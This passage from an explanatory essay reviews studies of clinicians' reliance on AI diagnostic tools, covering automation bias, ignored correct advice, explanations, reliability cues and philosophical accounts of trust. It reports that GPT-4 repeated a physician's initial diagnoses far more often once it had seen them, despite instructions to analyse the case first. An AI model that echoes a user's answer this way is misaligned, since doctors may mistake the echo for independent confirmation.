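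In both experiments, physicians gave the drug far more often to patients with the "high sensitivity" label and believed that it worked better for those patients. With the useless drug, they also believed that it worked for everyone. Only the first experiment measured how reliable physicians thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general, and neither made a significant difference to whom they treated.

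Part of the explanation is that acting on a wrong label can create evidence for it. In the first experiment, physicians treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the other 30. At the programmed recovery rates, they would have seen about 19 recoveries in the "high sensitivity" group and 14 in the other, which would seem to confirm the AI's labels. To detect the error, they had to compare recovery rates among only the treated patients in each group.

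This explanation does not work for the second experiment, in which about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group whether or not the physician treated them. The gap between the two effectiveness judgements was just as wide. Physicians left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated, and around 18 of those would have recovered, so the physicians had fairly good evidence that the drug was unnecessary. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people who often give a treatment and often see recovery tend to assume that the treatment causes the recovery.

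Deferring to the AI was reasonable at first, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. But the case for deference is weaker for the judgements of effectiveness, which physicians gave after seeing all 60 patients. A bigger problem is that no group saw unlabelled patients or labels from a human expert. Vinas's earlier experiments with lay people produced the same pattern without presenting the labels as the work of an AI, so labels in general may cause the mistake, whatever their source.

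### What planted errors can and can't show

The tools in these experiments were much less accurate than any a hospital should buy. The advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases and in half of the cases shown to one of Qazi's groups, and Vinas's labels were random. High error rates make experiments cheaper to run, but they affect the results in two opposite ways.

Experiments in which the AI is often wrong exaggerate the total damage from over-reliance. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were right in 79.7% of cases when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. At those rates, their overall accuracy would be 62% if 30% of suggestions were wrong and 78% if 3% were. But their behaviour may well change with the error rate. Someone who meets an error in every third or fourth case has more chances to become suspicious than someone whose software has been right for months.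 Experiments with many errors may therefore understate how likely clinicians are to accept a rare one.

The errors in experiments may also differ from those real software makes. Real software tends to fail on particular cases, such as blurred images or patients unlike those it was trained on, and doctors may find some of the same cases hard. A researcher can plant an error on an easy case that most doctors would have got right alone, or plant one so crude that most doctors spot it. Experiments often use an unusual mix of patients too. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how radiologists respond to an artificially high share of cancers, using equal numbers of women with cancer and healthy women. In the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez cites, standard reading found cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women.

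*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used errors that the AI made on its own rather than planted ones. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients with deliberately difficult conditions. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it ran in the background without showing the doctor anything. The doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them 74.6% of the time with the assistant's suggestions and 62.3% without them.

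When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Only the 17-point difference can be due to over-reliance on the advice, and in a study this small it could be chance. Dratsch's experiment has no comparable figure for clinicians who saw no suggestion. The gain in accuracy should also be discounted, because the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up and one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes it.

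### When clinicians ignore right advice

Doctors can lose a lot by ignoring correct advice, although wrong advice gets most of the attention. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports the best-known example, a trial from late 2023 in which fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases adapted from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

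A physician who copied out GPT-4's answers would have done much better, but under-reliance probably explains only part of this gap. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians asked whatever they liked, and eight of the 50 had never used the tool before. Some physicians probably rejected good answers, and others never got them because they asked a worse question. The trial did not separate these two causes.

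Later results suggest that the form of the advice matters. In the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians used a version of GPT customised to set out their assessment alongside its own and comment on both. They scored 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when the AI gave its opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when they gave theirs first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant.

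*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) measured how often clinicians reject good advice. Its six studies recorded the first judgements of more than 300 medical professionals, who read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or endoscopy recordings. A simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time advised them.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 28% of the time. Accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 3.5 according to its results section. Participants who were initially right and received wrong advice rejected it about five times as often as they followed it. Those who were initially wrong and received correct advice rejected it nearly twice as often as they followed it.

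These ratios correspond very roughly to a relative self-reliance of 0.84 and a relative AI reliance of 0.35. They add up to about 1.2, so the participants had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. Their main problem was switching too rarely, though this varied by group. The radiologists reading knee scans switched in 13% of disagreements and gained about 1 point in accuracy, while the seven specialists reading spinal X-rays switched in 44% and gained 9 points.

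Cabitza and colleagues also report appropriate reliance of only 28%, which is less alarming than it sounds. Their formula divides by all cases, including those where the doctor and the AI agree from the start. If both are right, the case counts as appropriate only if the doctor becomes more confident, so a doctor who is already sure of an obvious fracture can't score on that case. The doctor with the 200 X-rays would score 13% if the AI's agreement never changed their confidence and 93% if it always changed it in the right direction, even though the diagnoses would be the same.

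Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice. It appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts, according to Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), which summarises an August article in *JAMA*. What Dratsch found may therefore have a drawback, because experts who are reluctant to follow an AI will reject more of its right suggestions as well as more of its wrong ones.

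### Whether the pair beats each alone

A clinician working with an AI usually does better than the clinician alone, but not better than whichever of the two is stronger alone. In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta describes an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse.

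An example with invented numbers shows how both results can be true at once. Suppose a doctor is right in 700 of 1,000 cases and an AI in 800, and their errors are independent. Then only the AI is right in 240 cases and only the doctor in 140. Let the doctor handle disagreements like Cabitza's participants, accepting 35% of the right advice and falling for 16% of the wrong advice:

gain over the doctor alone = 0.35 × 240 − 0.16 × 140 = 84 − 22 = 62 cases

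The pair gets 762 cases right. Its accuracy is about six percentage points higher than the doctor's alone but almost four points lower than the AI's alone. The doctor corrects 118 of the AI's errors but replaces 156 of its correct answers with wrong ones.

Other reviews have found the same general pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on people working with generative AI in all fields. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination performed about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. Few of these tasks may resemble clinical work, and results varied enormously between studies. In cancer imaging, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted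 radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found a sensitivity of 79% with AI and 66% without it. Specificity also rose, from 82% to 87%, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

Three experiments with doctors compared all three options. The scores below come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*. The first row is Goh's trial.

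| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing six written cases, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Managing patients in five written cases, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Listing possible diagnoses for 302 difficult published cases, 2025 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Doctors with AI did about as well as the AI alone in the management trial, but did worse than it in both diagnostic studies. These models are now old, and stronger ones would probably make it harder for doctors to add anything. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, people gained most from AI when it was better than they were, although a better AI also gives them more correct advice that they could wrongly reject.

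One objection is that these experiments are too short. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in an earlier review by Vaccaro's team and found that most gave people little chance to learn about the AI. A doctor who has used a tool for a year may know where it fails in a way that nobody can after six cases. The criticism is fair, but Vinas's physicians received feedback on 60 patients in a row and still did not learn that the AI was wrong, so feedback alone may not be enough.

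MIRA, described in *Nature* in June 2026, is an AI agent that can question a patient, order tests and propose treatments inside an electronic health record. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, it diagnosed 87.8% of 311 emergency department cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for ten physicians, and requested more of the relevant procedures than the physicians did. These results raise the question of what a doctor would add.

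The physicians did not work with MIRA, so the study doesn't show whether a physician using it would have done better. The comparison also favours the software in some ways. The cases came from old records and covered only eight diagnoses, the simulated patients' answers came from discharge summaries, and the physicians worked in internal medicine, radiology or blood cancer rather than emergency medicine. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) nevertheless presents the system as a "co-pilot" for doctors. If doctors using it behaved like Cabitza's participants, their decisions might well be less accurate than MIRA's own.

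But nobody has shown that AI alone would do better in ordinary care. According to Medical Economics, most of the evidence for this idea comes from simulated cases, and a few studies since 2024 have found that doctors do as well as AI or better.

### Better diagnoses, similar outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test in real clinics so far, a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. The staff were clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it. AI Consult reads the notes as the officer types them and offers advice without being asked.

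An expert panel reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds that the panel considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds that it considered the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher. An earlier study of the same tool by Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

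The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other group. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimated range for the true effect was from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients.

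One reason why better diagnoses may not have changed outcomes is that the officers often did not follow the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert, its most serious warning, and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Partial use can be sensible, as with the intensive care clinicians who negotiated with their AI. But the panel considered the officers' decisions unjustified in 716 cases. At most 232 of these were outright refusals, so at least 484 were decisions to follow the advice partly or fully.

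Few patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment, only 17% in the AI group and 24% in the other group. Among feverish patients, 76% in the AI group received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the other group, so AI advice did little to change the old habit of prescribing antibiotics for fever. The panel judged diagnoses and plans from the officers' notes, so the tool may have improved the notes more than the care.

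Many patients whose treatment changes would have recovered anyway. Suppose treatment fails in 20 of every 1,000 patients, and a wrong diagnosis causes 5 of these failures. If the AI catches half of the wrong diagnoses, officers act on 60% of its corrections, and the new treatment works in two-thirds of those patients, the AI prevents one failure per 1,000 patients. These numbers are invented, but each step plausibly loses some of the benefit. A trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting such an effect, and more to allow for similarities between patients of the same officer. Agweyu and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 patients in total.

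Finally, 14 days is too short for some of the most valuable diagnoses to make a difference. Michigan Public (2026) reports that some months after the trial, a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri saw an infant and heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, a possible sign of a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a problem she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect and started medication, and the child may need surgery. If Njeri had sent the infant home, the child might have shown no visible harm within 14 days.

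## Calibration: matching reliance to what the tool can do

The clinicians in these experiments both followed wrong advice and ignored correct advice, so telling all of them to trust AI more, or less, would have helped some and harmed others. How much a clinician should rely on a tool depends on its actual capabilities, such as its accuracy and safety, so Ferrario expects reliance to be calibrated to them.

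### The tool, the clinician's opinion of it and what the clinician does

*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness. Actual trustworthiness combines all the properties that matter for the job. Nobody knows its true level exactly, and that level can fall as patients and medical practice change. Developers estimate it by testing the system before release. Perceived trustworthiness is the user's assessment, formed while using the system.

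Reliance is separate from both, because clinicians do not always act on their opinion of a tool. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, cite earlier experiments in which people rated AI advice as worse than human advice but followed both equally often. In Vinas's first experiment, physicians' opinions of the AI's reliability made no significant difference to whom they treated. Suppose Bob knows that his software often misses early disease, but accepts a negative reading at the end of a night shift because the waiting room is full. Telling him about this weakness would not help, because he already knows about it.

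Clinicians are also badly placed to assess a tool. As Ferrario points out, a doctor with a patient waiting can't run thousands of tests or inspect the data that developers used. The doctor can look at the image, compare it with similar ones or read a colleague's notes, but otherwise depends on certification by auditors and regulators. As a result, doctors often trust a device whose effect on patient outcomes no one has tested.

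Ferrario also argues that a belief about a tool is justified only if it comes from a way of assessing tools that is usually accurate. Bob's colleague who judges software by its polish holds an unjustified belief, even if the software is as good as it looks.

### Why calibrated reliance still leads to errors

Suppose Bob's software is right in 80% of the cases where they disagree, and Bob knows this. If he has no other evidence and both kinds of error are equally harmful, he should follow the software every time. He will then be wrong in one disagreement out of five, even though his reliance is perfectly calibrated.

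It may seem that Bob should instead match his reliance to the software's accuracy by following it in 80% of disagreements. If he picked those cases at random, he would do worse:

share right = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

To do better than 80%, Bob needs to know something about the particular case. The software's average accuracy can't tell him this, and it can badly mislead him about an unusual patient. Suppose the software is 90% accurate overall, but some patients have scars on their lungs from an old infection:

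| Patients | Number | Right readings | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No scars | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Scarred lungs | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The software does little better than chance on patients with scarred lungs, but there are so few of them that they hardly affect its average performance.

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists "Were patients like mine studied?" among seven questions to ask before trusting a tool. This is good advice, but the answer is often unsatisfying. If the manufacturer tested the software on only 20 patients with scarred lungs and it was right about 11 of them, its true accuracy in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%. The next patient may also have heart failure and an X-ray taken lying down, and the manufacturer may not have tested anyone with that combination.

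### Calibrated probabilities

Statisticians use "calibration" to describe the tool itself. Its probabilities are calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, if a tool estimates a 30% risk of sepsis for each of 100 patients, about 30 of them should develop it.

A well-calibrated program can still be useless. If 10% of the patients on a ward develop sepsis, a program that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone decide whom to treat. To do that, it also needs discrimination, which means giving higher scores to patients who will develop sepsis than to those who won't. *From Algorithm to Bedside* therefore tells clinicians to look for both.

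Calibrated probabilities make calibrated reliance easier but do not guarantee it. A doctor may dismiss a well-calibrated 30% because it sounds low, even though a 30% chance of sepsis is high enough to justify blood tests. Conversely, a doctor who has learned that the program's "60%" means about 30% in their hospital can still use the program well, even though it is poorly calibrated.

### Whether explanations help

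Clinicians need to know when the AI is likely to be wrong, and software that explains its outputs might help them. For example, an image program might highlight the parts of an X-ray that most affected its prediction. If it predicts pneumonia and highlights the lower left lung, the doctor can look there for signs of infection. If it highlights the collarbone, the doctor has a reason to reject the prediction.

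*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) offers a philosophical version of this argument, linking the justification for trusting a medical AI to the need to monitor it. If explanations gave a doctor good reason to think the tool is trustworthy, the doctor could reasonably check it less.

The argument assumes that the explanation shows why the software reached its conclusion and that doctors can recognise a bad reason. In *Explainable AI in healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) doubt the first assumption, arguing that many users want causal explanations and that the available methods often can't provide them. A highlighted patch of lung shows where the software found something relevant, but not why it classified the shadow there as pneumonia rather than fluid from heart failure.

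Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the second assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they showed 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each judged two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw image-based explanations of the models' predictions.

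| AI shown | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, although they should have made the bias easy to spot. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The improvement could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it gives little reason to expect one.

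Gaube and colleagues' X-ray study seems more encouraging. Radiologists and physicians in internal and emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice, sometimes with an annotation marking the abnormality. Annotations raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7%. The radiologists gained 3.4%, which was not statistically significant, perhaps because they already got most cases right.

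However, all of the advice in this study was correct, so an annotation that made physicians accept any advice would have produced the same improvement. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an earlier study by members of the same team in which some of the advice was wrong. All groups of physicians were susceptible to the wrong advice, and non-radiologists were more susceptible than radiologists. The physicians who gained most from annotations when the advice was correct may therefore also be misled most by them when it is wrong.

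Newer results also give little support for image explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* summarises an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In the study it rated most rigorous, 118 participants understood, trusted and liked explanations more if these showed how an image would have to differ for the AI to give a different result. But the participants were not experts, and liking an explanation does not show that someone can catch an error.

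### Citations as explanations

An LLM can explain an answer by citing its sources. A doctor can read a cited guideline and check whether it supports the answer, which is harder to do with a coloured patch highlighting part of an X-ray.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they also saw CORA's answer and citations and judged whether each source supported that answer. They could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

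Their willingness to follow CORA depended heavily on the citations:

| Initial answers | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched in 93 of 121 cases (77%) | Switched in 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Held firm in 8 of 23 cases (35%) | Held firm in 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues consider the fall from 92% to 35% a safety risk, and it is a large one. But the citations were also a useful guide. Among the disagreements in the table, CORA was right in 84% of those where a citation seemed supportive and 67% of the rest. The physicians were right to switch more often when they found support, but doing so also led them to accept more of the wrong answers that looked well sourced.

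The physicians made more errors by ignoring CORA than by deferring to it. They rejected its right answer 61 times and gave up their own right answer for its wrong one 17 times. Based on the study's counts, CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying all its answers.

When a citation seemed supportive, the physicians had little further ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their two shares add up to 1.12, compared with about 1 for random switching. This is a rough estimate because one of the shares is based on only 23 cases. The study also doesn't prove that the citations caused the switching, because a physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources favorably. The researchers told the physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but people may not be able to do that.

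### Showing how reliable an answer is

Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, argue that doctors mainly need to know how far to rely on each piece of advice, not how the software arrived at it. They propose showing information about the tool in general and about the individual output, including:

- A calibrated confidence score. Bob could follow a reading with 98% confidence and recheck one with 60%.
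- An out-of-distribution alert, which warns that the case differs from those the software learned from. A patient with badly scarred lungs might trigger one.
- Similar past cases. If the software showed Bob five earlier X-rays like this one, with the confirmed diagnoses, he could judge for himself how alike they are.

These cues would help with unusual patients, whose poorer results can be hidden by a tool's average accuracy, but the cues can fail in ways that are hard to notice. A confidence score is least dependable for patients unlike those in the training data, so doctors would also need the out-of-distribution alert, which may itself miss medically important differences. Software can also rate two X-rays as similar because they came from the same scanner. Cabitza and Parimbelli's letter makes an argument and does not test the cues on doctors.

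A study of 227 radiologists gives some indirect support. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School presented it in a keynote described in the *Third annual transplant AI symposium* report. The AI was more accurate at reading chest X-rays than 78% of the radiologists by one measure and 90% by another, but its advice did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and its uncertain advice made radiologists worse. Rajpurkar suggested showing radiologists AI advice only when they are unsure. That would avoid some harm, but it would not help a radiologist who is confident and wrong.

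### A traffic light for AI advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026) describes a randomised trial of a simple reliability cue. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Training alone had not been enough in the team's 2025 trial.

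Half of the physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The others also saw its accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who saw the additional information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences explains how the light works. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models are 100% confident. If the usual accuracy were 85%, for example, the light would work like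 this:

| Confidence of the three models | Average | Light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95%, 90%, 40% | 75% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 60% | 87% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

Averaging keeps one overconfident model from deciding the colour, but it can also let the other models outweigh the only one that has detected a mistake. In this example, if two models are 100% confident, the light turns red only when the third model's confidence is below 55%.

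A worse problem arises if the models make the same mistake. Suppose each one misses a tenth of the errors in the advice. All three will miss only one error in 1,000 if they miss them independently, but one in ten if they all miss the same ones. For each error that all three miss, a doctor may see a reassuring orange or green light next to wrong advice. Some overlap is likely because LLMs learn from much of the same text. One of the three checkers, GPT-5.1, also gave the advice.

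The trial probably overstates how well the light would catch errors in practice. Researchers wrote the mistakes into ChatGPT's recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was checking errors it had not made. A model often makes a real mistake because it assigns the wrong answer a high probability, and it may then give that answer a high rating. A fairer test would use errors that GPT-5.1 made on its own.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure. The light may account for most of the gain, because the accuracy figure was a poor guide to these recommendations, half of which were wrong. The overall score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether red lights also discouraged physicians from following some good recommendations. Still, a 7.6-point gain from a small change to the screen is more than image explanations have achieved.

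### Whether the doctor or the AI should answer first

Doctors are often advised to form their own view before looking at the AI's, so that its answer does not anchor their judgement. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 US physicians, using the customised GPT-4 system described earlier. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other 43 first worked through each case with conventional resources such as Google and medical references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers.

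The physicians averaged 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second. The often-quoted 75% for conventional resources is the second group's average before they saw the AI's answers, not the result of a separate group. Some of the second group's improvement may therefore have come from looking at the case again.

The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so the 3-point gap between the orders could be due to chance. However, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would affect a patient most.

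This seems to contradict the usual recommendation, but the AI in the trial was good enough, averaging 87% alone, that being anchored to its answers mostly helped. A weaker AI might well reverse the result. The researchers planted no errors, and they could not compare how well each group resisted wrong advice, because the physicians who saw the AI first never recorded an unaided answer.

Seeing the physician's diagnoses first also made the AI less independent. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. A physician who enters a wrong diagnosis may mistake the AI's repetition of it for independent confirmation.

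This problem also affects models newer than GPT-4. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined the same effect in models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its title indicates that a clinician's input can make an AI's advice better or worse.

Doctors can write down their own diagnosis first, give the AI only the facts of the case, and then compare the answers. This keeps the two opinions independent, so whether they agree is better evidence of whether the diagnosis is right. It does not stop doctors from clinging to their first answer, as many participants in Cabitza's six studies did.

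Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's also helps doctors calibrate their reliance over time. When they later learn the true diagnoses, they can see whether they or the AI tend to be right when the two disagree, and for which patients. If they always look at the AI's answer first, they can learn how often it is right, but not how often they would have been right without it.

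## Efficiency: how much checking is worth its cost

Every way of checking an AI tool takes time, including writing down a diagnosis before looking at the AI's. Bob, the fictional lung specialist, checks his X-ray software far more than his colleagues do because "you can never be too sure", but he relies on it no better than they do.

Bob is right that no amount of checking makes a reading certain, but he still has to decide when to stop. A check should be worth more than whatever else he could do with the time. Ferrario connects this to trust because a doctor who trusts the software more monitors it less.

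### Trust as reliance with less checking

Philosophers usually treat trust as reliance plus something else, such as a belief in the other person's goodwill. Ferrario instead treats trust as a property that reliance has to a greater or lesser degree. The idea comes from the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, who in 2010 described trust between software agents as a property of their relations that reduces the effort an agent needs to reach a goal. On Ferrario's view, anyone who relies on something also trusts it to some extent.

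Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, turned this view into mathematics. They start with what a person expects to gain by relying on someone or something:

expected gain = *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Here *G* is the gain if the job goes well, *L* is the loss if it goes badly, and *p* is the person's own estimate of the chance that it goes well, given the checking they plan to do. Loi and colleagues call the result the "stakes", which is confusing in medicine, where high stakes usually mean a large possible loss. They then propose two axioms:

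- For a given view of how reliable the other party is, more planned checking means less trust.
- For a given amount of planned checking, a greater expected gain means more trust.

Both apply only while *G* and *L* stay fixed, so they do not imply that doctors trust an AI more when a life depends on it. If *G*, *L* and the planned checking are all fixed, the expected gain can rise only if the doctor becomes more confident in the tool.

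Many functions satisfy these axioms. One of the simplest is:

trust = *ε* / (*ε* + *m*)

Here *m* is the cost of the planned checking, and *ε* is the expected gain from relying with no checking. Trust is 1 without any checking and falls towards 0 as the checking grows. A slightly different formula applies once there is enough checking to make success certain. Suppose Bob and a colleague both expect an unchecked reading to be worth 30 minutes of a doctor's time. If the colleague spends 2 minutes on checking, the colleague's trust is 30/(30 + 2), or 0.94. If Bob spends an hour, his trust is 30/(30 + 60), or 0.33.

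These numbers depend on the choice of function. In Loi and colleagues' example, Claire, a chief executive, will gain $150,000 if a project succeeds and lose $100,000 if it fails. She estimates a 60% chance of success without supervision and plans to spend $65,000 on supervising her staff. They calculate that her trust is 55% of the maximum, but the simpler function above gives 43% from the same facts. The levels are therefore useful only for comparisons that use the same function.

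Claire can't use either calculation to decide how much to supervise, because both assume that each dollar she spends on supervision raises her expected gain by exactly one dollar until success is certain. With no supervision, she expects to gain $50,000. If she spends $65,000 on supervision, she expects to gain $115,000, which is still $50,000 after subtracting the cost.

A high level of trust also doesn't show that a doctor relies on a tool well. Ferrario and Loi describe two physicians who both check a medical AI very little. One has used it many times, learned its error patterns and discussed its workings with the engineers. The other likes the interface and has heard colleagues praise it. They trust the AI equally, but only the first has good reason to. Ferrario and Loi also describe a physician who started the job a few days ago and checks everything, which is reasonable for someone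 who has never used the tool.

Trust can rise without saving any time. In Ferrario's example, Bob's hospital requires a fixed series of checks and a written rationale for each treatment decision. Bob can't skip these, but Ferrario argues that Bob's trust grows as he becomes more confident in the software. This fits the axioms, but a hospital manager would not call it efficiency, because Bob's decisions take as long as before.

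### Whether anyone can trust an AI

Some philosophers deny that a doctor can trust software. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) compares a burglar with a patient. Stan, the burglar, has watched Jane leave home at 9am every Monday for a month and relies on her to do it again. Brendan, the patient, is in more pain than usual and goes to the family doctor who has supported him through a chronic illness for 15 years, confident that she will find some way to help. Both men rely on someone, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane.

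Hatherley draws on two explanations of the difference between trust and reliance. Trusting people may require believing that they have the right motives, such as goodwill. Or it may mean believing that they ought to do the job and deserve blame if they don't. An AI has no motives, and it would make no sense to blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis. People would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. On either explanation, an AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, just as people rely on the sun to rise without trusting it.

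Loi and colleagues exclude cases like Stan's by requiring both parties to share a goal, although X-ray software may not have a goal to share. In a later paper, Ferrario defines reliance more broadly, to include even reliance on tides, and holds that all reliance involves some trust. This implies that Stan trusts Jane, and trusts her a great deal if he doesn't bother to watch the house that morning. That sounds wrong, so Ferrario seems to be giving "trust" a new meaning more than explaining its usual one.

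Hatherley is mainly worried about patients. If AI becomes more accurate than doctors at diagnosis and prognosis, doctors will have a duty to give its outputs more weight than their own judgement. For important decisions, patients will then depend on something that cannot care about them. Patients who trust their doctors are also more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and follow treatment, so a loss of trust could harm their health.

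Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, object to framing the problem as one of trust, for more political reasons. Governments and technology companies often describe public doubts about medical AI as a lack of trust, and respond with voluntary codes of ethics. But trusting people means accepting being vulnerable to them, and Kerasidou and colleagues see little reason for the public to accept this when companies profit from health data. They cite care.data, an English scheme to reuse patients' medical records that collapsed after people objected to commercial involvement and the loss of privacy. They want enforceable rules, rather than campaigns to build trust, so that companies behave predictably and it is clear who is accountable when an AI fails.

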